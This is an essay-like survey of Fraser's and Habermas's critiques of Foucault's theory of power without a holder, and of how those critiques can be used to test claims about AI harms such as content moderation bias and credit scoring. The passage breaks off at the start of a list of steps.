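# Normative critiques of theories of power without a holder, and their use in judging AI harms

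## What it means to say that power has no holder

Theories of power without a holder treat power as a pattern of relations and practices that shapes how people behave, and that no person or body owns or directs as a whole. The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984) developed the best-known one in the 1970s, in studies of prisons, schools, hospitals and sexuality. Nancy Fraser, Jürgen Habermas, Charles Taylor, Michael Walzer and other philosophers variously objected that such theories give no grounds for saying what is wrong with power, that no evidence could test them, or that they leave people with nothing definite to oppose. The dispute now has a practical use because some writers claim that artificial intelligence takes power from human beings even though nobody in particular takes it.

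### The ordinary picture

Most people think of power as something that one party has over another. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, defined this idea precisely: one party, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can make B do "something that B would not otherwise do". Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. The drivers do so, but they would have anyway, so the command shows no power. A policeman does have power over the drivers if he sends them left at an intersection where they would normally go straight.

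Dahl measured A's power over B as the difference between two probabilities, M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the chance that B does something if A acts and p₂ is the chance that B does it if A does not. Suppose a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, but a 99% chance if his teacher threatens to fail him for not reading it. The teacher's power over Jones's holiday reading is then 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Dahl added that A's action must come before B's response and that there must be some connection between them.

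The ordinary picture requires an A, but A can be a group, an office or a government, and A doesn't have to intend the result. Dahl allowed for a father whose son goes swimming every time he is asked to stay home and mow the lawn. M is then negative, and the father has a "negative power" that he never wanted. So the complaint "nobody meant this to happen" fits the ordinary picture. If a company's software changes what people read, the company can be A, whatever its staff intended.

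### Power in everyday practices

In his history of the prison, *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault described power as "exercised rather than possessed". On his account, a dominant class's advantage is the overall effect of the positions that people occupy, rather than a privilege the class owns. The people at the bottom help to keep that effect going.

Foucault takes small examples from schools and a workshop. His chapter "The means of correct training" describes Batencour's scheme for parish schools, which made the best pupils "officers". Observers wrote down who had left the bench or talked, visitors called on the families of absent children, and intendants supervised the other officers. Oppenheim's workshop rules of 1809 docked a worker half a day for an unannounced absence of more than five minutes. At the École Militaire in Paris, the founder insisted on a window between each pupil's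 room and the corridor. Foucault granted that the pyramid of supervisors has a "head", but held that the apparatus as a whole produces the power, since the supervisors too work under constant supervision.

*Foucault on Modern Power* (Fraser, 1981) describes three features that distinguish modern power from the power of a king. Modern power is local in origin. From the late eighteenth century, obscure doctors, wardens and schoolmasters worked out its techniques far from the centres of government, and only later did they become part of larger political strategies. It is continuous, whereas a king's officers had to be present and acted only now and then. It is "capillary", meaning that it reaches into gestures, habits and desires through daily routines.

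Fraser also calls this power "productive". A prohibition takes an option away from someone who already has wants, whereas training gives a person new abilities and habits, and often new wants. Foucault's main example is the examination. A teacher tests a pupil, compares the result with an average and records it in a file, and from then on the pupil is a "case" whom others can rank, correct and describe. The same procedure produces both knowledge about the child and power over the child, which is why Foucault wrote of "power-knowledge". Fraser uses the phrase "power/knowledge regime" for a network of institutions and procedures, together with the criteria its members use to sort true from false. Productive power makes losses hard to measure, because if a practice helped to form a person's wants, it is not enough to ask what that person wanted before the practice interfered.

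Foucault called his historical method genealogy. A genealogist takes a practice that seems necessary, such as locking up offenders to reform them, and traces the contingent steps by which it came about. Foucault wrote that he had learned to see the prison this way less from history than from the prison revolts of his own time, which were against cold and overcrowding but also against model prisons, tranquillizers and the educational services. A genealogy can show that people could have arranged things differently, but it takes a further argument to show that they should have.

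### The Panopticon

Foucault's best-known model of control is the Panopticon, a design for an inspection building that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham published at the end of the eighteenth century. A ring of cells surrounds a tower. Each cell spans the full thickness of the ring and has an outer and an inner window, so daylight from outside shows the inmate in outline to anyone in the tower. Side walls isolate the inmates from one another, and blinds and zigzag passages prevent them from seeing whether anyone is in the tower.

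The inmate can always see the tower, but he can never tell whether anyone is watching from it. Since misbehaviour is always a risk, he behaves even when no guard is there, and in effect does the guard's work himself. Foucault concludes in his chapter on the Panopticon that it does not matter who operates the building. The director's family, friends, visitors or servants could take his place, even out of curiosity or malice, and the effect would be the same. In the interview *The Eye of Power*, he added that violent rule provokes revolts, while inspection needs no weapons and very few staff once each person has become "his own overseer".

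People have often read too much into the example. Foucault warned in that interview that surveillance is far from the only modern technique of power, or even the main one. Gehring's *The Inverted Eye. Panopticon and Panopticism, Revisited* argues that two waves of readers misread Foucault's analysis, and cites his description of the building as a "diagram of a mechanism of power reduced to its ideal form". The Panopticon also has a holder in a plain sense, since somebody drew the plans, and somebody would have to pay for the building and could order its demolition. The example shows that control can work regardless of who is watching, or whether anyone is, but not that nobody set it up.

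### "Intentional and nonsubjective"

The key text on control that nobody set up is *The Will to Knowledge* (1976), the first volume of Foucault's *History of Sexuality*. Foucault wrote that power relations are "both intentional and nonsubjective". They are intentional because people who exercise power have aims that an observer can usually identify, such as a headmaster's wish for quiet dormitories or a doctor's wish for healthy children. They are nonsubjective because no individual decides the overall pattern these efforts produce. Foucault told his readers not to look for a headquarters. Neither the ruling caste, nor the groups that control the state, nor the people who make the biggest economic decisions direct the entire network. Local tactics connect, spread and support one another until they form a comprehensive system whose logic is clear, although often nobody invented it.

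One of Foucault's cases is the campaign against masturbation by children, which lasted nearly two centuries in the West. Parents, teachers, doctors and eventually psychologists all took charge of the child's sexuality. Doctors at first advised parents on how to watch their children, but by the end psychiatrists treating the child had begun to question the parents' own sexuality. The parents who first sent for the doctor can hardly have wanted this. Foucault also did not think that such systems leave people helpless. Nineteenth-century psychiatry classed homosexuality as a disorder, and homosexuals then used much of its vocabulary to demand recognition.

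The word "intentional" can be read in two ways here. On a modest reading, many purposeful acts have a joint result that nobody chose, as when each driver takes the quickest route and together they cause a jam. On a bolder reading, the joint result has an aim of its own, and anyone who holds this view must explain what keeps the individual acts serving that aim when no one directs them. Foucault's talk of "great anonymous, almost unspoken strategies" suggests the bolder reading, but the modest one is enough for the case of the doctors and parents.

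### The definition of 1982

Foucault defined power most carefully in *The Subject and Power* (1982). To exercise power is to act on other people's actions, including those they have not yet taken. Violence differs because it acts directly on a body and closes off alternatives. Power is also distinct from consent, although people may consent to it. Someone who exercises power incites, seduces, or makes a course of action easier or harder, but the other person must still have several courses open. Foucault wrote that a slave in chains is under physical constraint and therefore not in a power relation. He used "government" in its broad sixteenth-century sense, which covered the direction of children, souls, families and the sick. To govern in this sense is to structure the field in which others can act.

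The teacher's threat to Jones is an exercise of power on both Dahl's account and Foucault's. Foucault's definition also draws attention to the person who writes a timetable, lays out a hospital ward or decides which boxes an application form will have. It is still close to Dahl's in one respect, because Foucault said in 1982 that to speak of structures or mechanisms of power is to suppose that "certain persons exercise power over others". In its most defensible form, the claim that power has no holder therefore means that nobody owns or directs the whole pattern, although people act on one another at every point in it.

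Kaspar Villadsen (2024), in *'The Subject and Power'*, finds two different subjects in Foucault's essay of that name. In the first half, experts and officials shape people from within and tie them to an identity. In the second half, people make their own choices in surroundings that others have arranged. Anyone who claims that power has shifted should say whether it changed what people want or what options they have, because the two changes call for different evidence.

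The definition also makes power very common. Foucault called a society without power relations an abstraction, but added that this does not make any existing power relation necessary. Identifying power somewhere is therefore not a criticism of it. In 1984 he distinguished power from domination, partly to say which kinds of power deserve opposition.

### How it works, whether it is bad, and who should answer for it

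Arguments about power often treat these three questions as one. Foucault gave priority to the "how". In the 1982 essay he preferred to ask the "flat and empirical" question of what happens, rather than what power is and where it comes from. Fraser uses the term "bracketing" for the way he set aside the liberal vocabulary of rights, contract and legitimate authority to look at how power operates. She credits bracketing with his best discoveries, but complains that he never made clear whether he had suspended only the liberal standards or all standards.

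Batencour's classroom shows that how control works, whether it is bad, and who should answer for it are separate questions. A visitor could establish how the control works by watching, and would see that pupils keep quiet because other pupils write down their names. Judging whether it is bad also requires a standard, and a view of an arrangement that may teach poor children to read while teaching them to inform on each other. Even then, the visitor would still have to decide who should answer for it. It might be the master, the person who designed the scheme, the parish that adopted it, or all of them for different parts.

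Someone may have to answer for an arrangement that nobody designed if they could easily change it but leave it alone. A practice that forms what people want does not necessarily wrong them, since learning to read also forms people's wants.

### The checks for a claim about AI

Recommender systems select what people see, scoring systems rank them for loans and jobs, and AI labour may replace the work that has given people a say. Influence could therefore move away from people without anyone deciding that it should. The thesis of gradual disempowerment is the broadest version of this worry. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes algorithmic intermediaries that shape which alternatives officials consider. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) compares AI with the techniques of government that, in Foucault's history, made the sovereign's law relatively less important. It argues that the power of autonomous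 AI neither comes from law or the state nor is authorised by them.

A claim of this sort has to pass six checks, best taken in this order:

1. What value judgement does the description already contain? A word like "erosion" condemns as well as describes, and the person who uses it should be ready to state the standard and defend it.
2. Does the theory undercut its own criticism? If power shapes everything that counts as knowledge, the critic's knowledge is no exception.
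3. Does the charge of domination presuppose freedom, truth or real interests, meaning what is good for people as against what they now say they want? A critic who has rejected these ideas cannot quietly rely on them.
4. Against which baseline does the critic measure the loss, when AI may have changed the beliefs and wants of the people concerned?
5. What evidence would show the claim to be false?
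6. Can the critic tell a better regime from a worse one, and find the people who could change it?

A claim that passes all six still needs a standard for judging the loss of power wrong. In his later work, Foucault proposed keeping domination to a minimum. The German philosopher Rainer Forst proposes a right to justification, under which nobody may subject people to rules or power without reasons that hold for everyone concerned. These standards are easier to apply to an automated refusal of credit, because there is a lender to ask for reasons. When humans gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, it may be unclear whom to ask.

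## Finding the value judgement inside a description of power

The first of the six checks is to ask what value judgement a description already contains. The argument for this check comes from Fraser's 1981 article on Foucault. She admired his history of modern power but concluded that he could not explain why anyone should oppose that power.

### What Foucault got right

Fraser argues that if Foucault's history is correct, several familiar kinds of politics are inadequate. The politics of liberation assumes that power mainly forbids desires. Modern power also helps produce the desires it forbids, so acting on them is not necessarily a revolt. Capturing the state or the economy is not enough either, because a party could take over every ministry and factory without changing the examinations, case files and ward rounds. Foucault also thought that power holds people more through what they do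 every day than through what they believe, so exposing false beliefs will not free them. Fraser doubts that anyone holds the opposite view in its crudest form, but she finds the reminder useful.

Instead of these approaches, she sees support for a "politics of everyday life", in which people treat the family, schools, medicine, psychiatry and sexuality as political matters they can change together. She says this is probably the most important feature of Foucault's thought.

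An opponent of modern power can use these strategic lessons to decide where to resist it but, as Fraser points out, the lessons presuppose that there is a reason to resist.

### Setting legitimacy aside

Liberal political theorists ask whether power is legitimate. They picture a ruler who must act within limits and may not violate certain rights. Foucault set this question aside, along with the question of whether the knowledge that prisons and clinics produce is true. Fraser finds both the scope and the purpose of this move unclear. He may have suspended these questions temporarily to see power afresh, leaving room to judge it later. Or he may have held, on principle, that nobody can justify a judgement that applies across different regimes of power.

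Foucault argued against the liberal picture that if power circulates everywhere, there is no power-free zone for rights to protect. He also suggested that talk of rights can hide domination. Fraser notices that the argument changes character here. Whether the liberal picture fits modern power is a question about concepts and facts, but to call something "domination" is to condemn it. The finding that power is everywhere removes at most one traditional support for the liberal standard, and does not settle which standard to adopt.

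Foucault's readers have therefore been able to understand him in four ways:

- He gives a neutral account of power.
- He condemns modern power by an alternative standard that he has not stated.
- He has found a way to criticise power without any standard.
- He has shown that politics does not need standards at all.

These readings cannot all be true. A neutral account condemns nothing, so it cannot also rest on a hidden standard of condemnation. If Foucault does rely on a hidden standard, he has not criticised power without a standard or shown that politics can do without one. His wording also counts against the neutral reading. Fraser cites phrases such as "the disciplinary society" and "the carceral archipelago", and his frequent use of "subjugation".

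### Why struggle?

In several interviews Foucault said that he looked at power as a strategist looks at a war. He replaced the contrast between legitimate and illegitimate power with a contrast between struggle and submission. On this view, "domination" only describes which side has the advantage. Fraser replies that a military analyst can normally say who is fighting whom, while Foucault denies that some people have power and others lack it. Her more serious objection is that a description of a battle gives nobody a reason to join either side. Yet Foucault calls for resistance, so she asks, "Why is struggle preferable to submission?"

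Any reason for opposing a form of power depends on a judgement that something is good or bad, whether the reason is that prisoners suffer, that pupils have no say in how the school treats them, or that people should run their own lives. Someone who says only "I side with the prisoners" has declared a loyalty, but has given a person who sides with the guards no reason to change sides.

Fraser then looks for an alternative standard in Foucault's own vocabulary. She grants that he extended "domination" to cover the slow physical drill that makes people skilled and conforming. But describing more fully what drill does to people does not explain what is wrong with it.

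Fraser also compares Foucault with Karl Marx, who argued that the supposedly free and equal wage contract is in fact coercive and unequal. Marx's criticism relies on the values of freedom and reciprocity, and Foucault may be doing something similar when he shows that a supposedly neutral social science involves coercion. When Fraser asks what is wrong with the society in *Discipline and Punish*, Immanuel Kant's answer comes to mind: it treats people merely as means and violates their dignity and autonomy. Foucault cannot easily rely on this answer, because he treats that family of ideas as an instrument of domination. Fraser calls the result a "curious amalgam of amoral militaristic description, Marxian jargon, and Kantian morality".

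Habermas later made a similar charge, which he called cryptonormativism. Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, answers that Foucault did state a standard openly, in an interview three years after Fraser's article.

Fraser traces the confusion to the word "power". Foucault sometimes uses it for the rules that every practice has, which enable people to do things only by constraining them, as the rules of a language do. Nobody can object to a practice simply because it has rules. But he also uses "power" for the coercion by which officials extract information from people, which may well be avoidable. If one word covers both, a reader can wrongly conclude that coercion is unavoidable because power is, or that rules are bad because coercion is. The sociologist Max Weber and his successors distinguished between authority, force, violence and domination, and Fraser complains that Foucault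 wrote as if he were unaware of their work.

### Fraser's later essays

*Unruly Practices* (Fraser 1989) reprinted the article with two more essays on Foucault. The first, from 1983, examines his hint that people should resist in the name of "bodies and pleasures" instead of rights. Foucault thought the language of rights now helps to disguise discipline. Fraser answers that the language of bodies and pleasures is free of this problem only because nobody speaks it yet. As far as she can imagine such a politics, it resembles the pleasure-based ethics of Bentham, who designed the Panopticon. She expects most people to find it clearer to say that a panopticon violates rights than that it offers a poor economy of pleasures. She admits that this argument is somewhat conservative, since it uses present intuitions to judge a proposal for changing them, but says we have no other standards to use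 until someone offers a convincing alternative.

Fraser's 1985 essay responds to Habermas, who had called Foucault a "Young Conservative", after a group of anti-modern German intellectuals of the 1920s and 1930s. Fraser asks in what sense Foucault rejected humanism, the tradition that appeals to autonomy, dignity and rights. If he rejected only the theory that these ideals rest on a timeless human nature, she argues, his project is good but unfinished. If he thought that the ideals no longer work against modern forms of control, his evidence is thin, because it comes mainly from one episode, the eighteenth-century European prison reform movement.

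Foucault may also have thought that autonomy is bad in itself. To test this, Fraser uses a thought experiment from Hubert Dreyfus and Paul Rabinow, two sympathetic interpreters of Foucault. It describes a society whose members have absorbed its norms so fully that it needs no guards, therapists or confessors. Nobody stands above anyone else, and everyone polices themselves. Fraser concedes that a defender of autonomy would find it hard to show that these people are not really autonomous. The defender could still say, "If that's discipline, I'm for it." The critic must then explain what is wrong with such a society without appealing to autonomy, and Foucault never showed how to do that.

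By 1985, however, Fraser was also less sure of the familiar standard. Some feminist philosophers were arguing that autonomy is a masculine ideal, and she thought their debate might lead to a revised idea of autonomy.

Fraser's later essay, *From Discipline to Flexibilization?* (2003), puts aside her earlier criticisms of Foucault, which she still thought pertinent, to question what she had once called his "empirical insights". She argues that he described the age of mass production and the national welfare state just as it was ending. Experts in that period tried to train people to regulate themselves. Fraser saw regulation moving across borders and into markets, and profiling separating the "capable", who are expected to manage themselves, from others who face outright repression. A writer who uses Foucault's description of discipline in a paper on AI therefore has to show that it fits present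 institutions, as well as supply a normative standard.

### A procedure for texts on AI

Fraser's argument suggests a way of reading any text that combines a theory of diffuse power with a complaint:

1. Mark the sentences that describe. These are claims that people with different politics could check in the same way, such as "the system rejects 40% of applicants".
2. Mark the words that condemn. A rough test is to add "and that is fine". "The exam excludes half the candidates, and that is fine" makes sense. "The exam oppresses half the candidates, and that is fine" does not, so "oppresses" condemns. Some words, "exclusion" among them, can do either job depending on the sentence.
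3. Write down the standard that would take a reader from the description to the condemnation. Then look for a place where the author states and defends it, and for any place where the author rejects it.

*Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2025) compares the Catholic Church's treatment of Galileo with technology companies' content moderation, using Foucault's idea that institutions regulate which truths count as legitimate. *AI Literacy* (Lund and Teel, 2026) uses the same idea to criticise courses that teach people to use AI competently without teaching them to question or govern it.

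| Paper | Description | Condemnation | Standard needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torkestani and Mansouri | Filters wrongly flag Sudanese Arabic as toxic at three times the global average | "epistemic silence" | Speakers of every language deserve equally accurate treatment |
| Torkestani and Mansouri | Fewer than 5% of appeals succeed in languages that make up under 1% of the moderation training data | "opacity" | People who face a penalty deserve a fair hearing |
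| Lund and Teel | Only paying subscribers get the most capable models | "inequities" | Access to knowledge should not depend on income |
| Lund and Teel | Users receive answers from systems they had no part in shaping | "consumer" | People should help to govern what shapes their beliefs |

The standards in the last column are liberal, egalitarian or democratic, and none of them follows from Foucault's account of power and knowledge. Many readers will share these standards, and the papers' conclusions may be right. The standards still need a defence, because the conclusions depend on them as well as on the descriptions of power.

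Torkestani and Mansouri report, for example, that indigenous languages often get too little moderation, which exposes their speakers to harassment. They object to this neglect and want equal protection, which sometimes requires more control. A critic who objected to moderators' power as such would welcome the neglect. Even the phrase "false positive" implies that some posts really are toxic and that a filter can be right or wrong about them.

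The comparison with Galileo also carries a judgement. Almost every reader already thinks it was wrong to threaten an astronomer with prison for his theory, and the parallel can lead them to feel the same about content moderation. But the usual objection to Galileo's trial is that it violated freedom of inquiry. Meta's total of 22.9 million removals for hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 does not show whether those removals violated a similar freedom.

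Torkestani and Mansouri also rely on values when they propose remedies. They want at least 30% of the seats on AI standards committees to go to people from the Global South, indigenous communities and linguistic minorities. Equal representation per person would give these groups far more seats than that, because most of the world's people live in the Global South, while allocating seats by technical expertise might give them fewer. Torkestani and Mansouri never say which principle of representation produces their figure.

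Lund and Teel write that "selectivity is always a form of power". This is true in Fraser's harmless sense, but it applies equally to a library catalogue, an encyclopedia and the curriculum they propose, so it cannot show that an AI system is worse than any of these. They are more open about their values than the other two authors, because they name the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who wanted education to help oppressed people change their world, and the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who wrote about injustice in matters of knowledge. But they do not defend those values to a reader who doubts them.

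That reader might begin with the gap between experts and everyone else. Lund and Teel grant that AI gives people of modest means legal, medical and financial information that used to require an expensive professional. They object that people with more education gain even more, so the gap may widen. This change is an improvement if what matters is how well the worst-off do, but it may be a loss if the gap itself matters. The facts are the same either way, so the verdict depends on a choice between two ideas of equality that the paper doesn't discuss.

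Their contrast between a "consumer" and an "agent" raises a similar difficulty. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to renew a passport, gets the right answer and is satisfied. A critic who says she has lost something needs an ideal of autonomy or democratic participation, and must explain why it applies to renewing a passport.

Once an author states the standard, the judgement depends less on Foucault's theory. A filter that makes three times as many mistakes with one language as with another is unfair whether or not power and knowledge are intertwined. Critics can still use the theory to decide where to look, such as at the threshold at which a filter acts or the form on which a user appeals.

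### When to suspend judgement

A researcher can legitimately put judgement aside to find out how something works. For example, they could study how moderation changes what Sudanese users write before deciding whether it should. Judging too early can also hide the mechanism. If Foucault had asked only whether schools violated anyone's rights, he might have overlooked the examination, since a teacher can examine and rank a class without breaking any law.

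*On Possibilising Genealogy* surveys how Foucault's defenders have replied to Fraser and Habermas. Some say that Foucault's work needs no normative standard, while others find one in his idea of freedom. Lorenzini observes that virtually all of them concede that genealogy opens up room for change without committing anyone to use it. He argues that it can also create a commitment, because Foucault's histories record people who resisted, and readers who see themselves as part of the same "we" become committed to carrying on the struggle. But crowds have also resisted compulsory vaccination in Victorian England and the desegregation of schools in the American South, so readers need a standard to decide which struggles to continue.

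Suspending judgement becomes a fault when an author recommends something, such as a quota, a public register of models or a new curriculum, and still offers no standard. An author is also at fault for suspending only other people's standards, for instance by dismissing rights as a disguise for power while relying on readers to be angry that a company has violated them. An author who holds on principle that nobody can justify judgements across regimes of power cannot later say that AI systems govern knowledge worse than the newspapers and search engines that came before them.

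## Checking that the theory does not undercut its own criticism

A critic can count a filter's errors without being able to say why they are wrong. But if power determines what is true as well as what people value, the count is also in doubt, and the critic's findings are no more reliable than the company's. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised this objection to Foucault in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), which devotes two of its twelve lectures to him.

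### Three reductions and three charges

In *The Genealogical Writing of History*, Habermas (1986) argues that Foucault attempts three reductions, each treating one thing as nothing more than another. Foucault reduces what people mean to what an outside observer can explain, the validity of their claims to effects of power, and what ought to be to what is. Habermas thinks all three attempts fail and leave Foucault open to charges of presentism, relativism and cryptonormativism respectively.

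His example of the reduction of meaning comes from the historian Paul Veyne. A historian might look at the reasons people gave for banning gladiatorial contests in late Rome and credit the influence of Christianity. The genealogist instead explains the ban by a change in the form of power. Rulers who had treated the people as a flock of sheep now treated them as children in need of education, who could not be left to enjoy bloodshed. On this account, the arguments for the ban are only by-products of the new practice, and the historian does not need to consider their meaning.

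A historian who works like this claims to see each age from outside. Habermas replies that Foucault can describe one form of power only by comparing it with others, and that his comparisons always refer back to the discipline of his own time. Habermas calls this presentism. Foucault had already seen the difficulty, and wrote in *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969) that his discourse was "avoiding the ground on which it could find support".

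Presentism is a fairly mild fault. A historian who studies Victorian credit files because banks now use AI can still be right about what the files contained. The charge is serious only when someone claims to have no standpoint, or keeps only those features of the past that resemble the present. A writer who presents the school register, the census and the credit score as steps towards AI should also say what those practices were for at the time.

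Relativism is more damaging. If a claim's validity consists in its effects of power, a psychiatrist's statements are true only in the sense that they help psychiatrists govern patients. Foucault's history of psychiatry would then be true only in the sense that it helps Foucault and his followers. Yet he wanted to improve on the "human sciences", such as psychology and criminology. Habermas points out that, on this theory, one account could be better than its rivals only by driving them out.

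Foucault tried to support his histories in a different way, by drawing on what patients, nurses, prisoners and guards knew from experience and official science had dismissed. Habermas compares this with the view of the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács that wage labourers were in a position to see through ideology because history had made their interest everyone's interest. Foucault had no such philosophy of history. If the excluded win, their knowledge becomes the new official knowledge, and by his theory it is no truer than what it replaced.

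People whom an AI system has misclassified are often excellent witnesses because they know things about their own lives that the developers do not. Their lack of power may explain why nobody asked them, but it doesn't make them right.

Habermas accuses Foucault of cryptonormativism, which means relying on values he does not state. In making this charge, Habermas takes up Fraser's question of why anyone should struggle against power, and her suspicion that Foucault's criticism rests on familiar standards. He adds a comparison with Max Weber, who stated his values openly and kept them separate from his analysis. Foucault, by contrast, wrote as a dissident even though he mocked the belief on the left that power is bad and its victims good.

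Habermas also asks whether the body could supply the missing standard, since the body is always what suffers in Foucault's histories. He concludes that pain can give people a motive for resisting but not a justification. Foucault could not have used the body as a standard anyway, because he denied that an unspoilt nature lies beneath power, such as a spontaneous madness behind the asylum walls.

### The performative contradiction

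A performative contradiction occurs when what a person asserts conflicts with what they must take for granted in asserting it. "I am not saying anything" is a simple case. Suppose a critic of a bank's system for scoring loan applicants argues as follows:

1. Every claim to truth is nothing but an effect of power.
2. "This system misrepresents the applicants" is a claim to truth.
3. Therefore it is nothing but an effect of power.

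The critic wants people to distrust the scores because they misrepresent the applicants, who may, for example, repay more often than the scores suggest. The conclusion takes that reason away. The bank can answer that its scores are an effect of its power and the criticism is an effect of the critic's, which leaves only a contest of power that the bank will usually expect to win.

The argument depends on the words "nothing but". If the critic had said only that power influences every claim to truth, it would follow that power had influenced the critic too. The critic could admit that without giving up the criticism.

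Wolf's *Foucault's Ethics of Power* divides Habermas's objection into three claims. The first is that Foucault's analysis of discourse denies objective, universal truth. The second is that criticism requires standards, which only universal principles can ultimately justify. The third is that Foucault's criticism of power therefore has no justified standard, and that it also assumes the kind of validity he has denied.

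These claims are independent. Anyone who asserts something while denying that assertions can be true contradicts themselves, whatever they think about universal principles. The claim about standards draws much more on Habermas's own philosophy, and a critic can reject it. Applicants can hold a bank to its published lending rules, or to a law that both sides accept, without showing that the rule binds all people at all times.

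### "Power" as a finding and as a condition of knowledge

Habermas also objects that Foucault uses "power" in two incompatible ways, a charge Garcia (2026) restates in *Um cético contemporâneo*. Sometimes power is an empirical finding. A historian learns from the archives how wardens and doctors controlled people through timetables and files, and the archives might have shown something else. At other times power is what makes knowledge about human beings possible, a kind of condition that philosophers after Kant call "transcendental". Kant located this condition in the knowing mind, and on Habermas's reading Foucault moves it to anonymous power.

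Archives can show how power worked in certain prisons and clinics, but they cannot show that power underlies all knowledge of people. If it does, power also determines what counts as evidence, so the archives are not an independent check on the theory.

Habermas also argues that Foucault's concept of power comes from the philosophical tradition Foucault wanted to leave. In that tradition, power means acting successfully on things, and success depends on true beliefs. A general with a wrong map, for example, is likely to lose. Foucault reversed this and made truth depend on power, but Habermas thinks the reversal does not free Foucault from the tradition.

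Writers on AI can overgeneralize in the same way. Internal documents might show that one company tuned its feed to keep people watching. They would not support the broader claim that platforms produce everything their users can know. The writer's own discovery would count against that claim, because the writer is also a user.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Habermas accused Foucault of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin. For example, criminology developed alongside the prison, but its claims may still be true. Visker replies in *Habermas on Heidegger and Foucault* that Foucault did not infer falsehood from origin. He asked the prior question of what makes a statement a candidate for truth or falsity at all. Every discipline has rules about methods, concepts and relevance, and its members ignore statements that break them. Foucault called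 such a set of rules a "regime of truth". Whether a candidate is true can still depend on the facts.

A credit application may have boxes for income, address and past defaults, but none where an applicant can say that she has repaid every loan from her neighbours. The bank therefore never considers this, even though it is true. Here power has affected which claims are considered without making any of them true or false.

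Visker adds that some limits of this kind are necessary, because if anybody could say anything, a discourse would have no way to sort true from false. He answers the charge about the two uses of "power" by arguing that the power that makes knowledge possible is this necessary limitation, which Foucault found operating within particular strategies. But Visker grants, much as Fraser had complained, that Foucault sometimes confused necessary limits with avoidable ones. The critic of the credit form therefore has to show that this omission is avoidable and harmful.

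Foucault's late remarks support Visker's reading. In an interview excerpted in Foucault News (2021), he said that truth is a construction in some "games of truth" and not in others. He also complained that people thought he had said madness does not exist, when he had asked how institutions came to treat madness, under its changing definitions, as a mental illness. Habermas can point to other texts, such as an essay on Nietzsche in which Foucault wrote that "all knowledge rests upon injustice", though it is hard to tell Nietzsche's view from Foucault's there.

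Origins do sometimes give a reason for doubt. Suppose a bank trained its system on its own past decisions, and its staff had refused almost everyone from one district. The bank has no record of whether those people would have repaid. The system would then give the district low scores whether or not its residents were good risks, so the scores are poor evidence that they are bad risks. To show that the residents would have repaid, the critic would need other evidence, perhaps from a lender that did accept them.

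### Did Habermas attack the real Foucault?

When Foucault died in 1984, Habermas admitted that they had met only once and that perhaps he had not understood Foucault well, but he did not withdraw his objection. Schmidt (2013) reports in *Misunderstanding Foucault* that the main claim of Habermas's eulogy was that Foucault had come to realise his theory of power undermined the norms on which his own criticism rested.

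Biebricher (2005), in *Habermas, Foucault and Nietzsche*, argues that Habermas deeply misunderstood genealogy. Habermas took it for a "super-science" that aimed at true objectivity, then showed that it fell short. Biebricher thinks this description fits Foucault's earlier method, archaeology, in which Foucault claimed to describe systems of knowledge from a neutral position. As a genealogist, Foucault admitted that he wrote from inside power relations and had an interest in the outcome. He combined documents with exaggeration and alarming comparisons to make the present look strange, and once said, "I have never written anything but fictions", though he added that this did not mean truth was absent. On this reading, he could readily concede a good deal of relativism and presentism.

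The defence works by reading Foucault as claiming less, and a critic of AI may need the stronger claims. A history that makes credit scoring look strange can prompt an investigation. But a court deciding whether a bank treated someone unfairly needs to know what the bank did, and an admittedly one-sided account, written to disturb, does not establish that.

Ashenden and Owen collected other replies in *Foucault contra Habermas* (1999), where James Tully's chapter sets out four objections that Foucault could make to Habermas. David Owen's account of genealogy, which Biebricher discusses, requires less of the reader than the appeal to fiction. Owen describes people as captive to a perspective when they can see a practice in only one way, and genealogy frees them by showing them another. A historian can do this with ordinary, checkable facts. For example, if lenders once judged applicants by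 interview, automated scoring is not the only way to lend money.

Garcia defends Foucault as a sceptic who distrusts general theories of human nature and history but still makes recommendations. Such a sceptic can want fewer people in prison because prisons fail to reduce crime or reform offenders, without believing that human beings are essentially free. This position avoids the contradiction about truth, provided the sceptic accepts that evidence can show prisons fail. The argument still relies on a value, since someone who thinks prisons exist to make offenders suffer will not mind that they fail to reform anyone.

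### Habermas's standard needs a defence too

Habermas finds his own standard in ordinary conversation. Garcia explains that, for Habermas, people who try to reach an understanding implicitly claim that what they say is true, that the norms behind their actions are right, and that they are sincere. Others may challenge any of these claims. In an ideal discussion, nobody is arbitrarily excluded or coerced, and only the better argument prevails. Forst later developed this approach into his right to justification.

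Visker doubts that Habermas can show as much as he needs to. Habermas wants people to be able to judge regimes of truth, as well as statements within them, by how well the resulting practices succeed and how much people learn when they move from one regime to another. He draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory of development, which Visker sees no compelling reason to adopt. To rely on it, one would have to show that two regimes can always be tested against each other, even when they disagree about what is relevant. If one school of medicine relies on patients' reports of pain and another on laboratory results, survival rates may settle some of their disputes, but not whether a patient who survives in pain has recovered.

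These doubts weaken Habermas's demand that every critic find a universal foundation. But critics who call all truth an effect of power would contradict themselves even if Habermas had no theory of his own.

Ingram (2005), in *Foucault and Habermas*, treats the two philosophers as complementary. In his view, both value rights and democratic institutions and recognise that such institutions constrain people as well as enable them. Foucault gives priority to the individual's freedom to shape a life, and Habermas to a just democracy. A critic of the scoring system could use Foucault's methods to discover that the form silences certain applicants, and Habermas's standard to explain why they should have been heard.

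### Testing a claim about AI

Theories that connect power with knowledge differ in what they imply for the critic's own statement that "this system misrepresents the applicants".

| What the critic holds about power | Effect on the critic's own statement | What the critic must still show |
|---|---|---|
| A claim is true only in the sense that power makes people accept it | The statement gives no reason to doubt the scores | Nothing can help until the critic gives up the thesis |
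| Power decides which statements get a hearing | The statement can be true | The system ignores something true and relevant |
| Power influences what people believe | The statement can be true | The influence made the scores unreliable |
| All accounts are perspectives, and the critic claims no truth for this one | There is no contradiction, but the bank's account is as good | Evidence, which means claiming truth after all |

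Habermas's objection does not defeat the two middle positions. They are also enough to support most complaints about AI, because a critic can say that a company controls which facts count without saying that it controls what the facts are.

Writers on AI can test their own argument in four steps:
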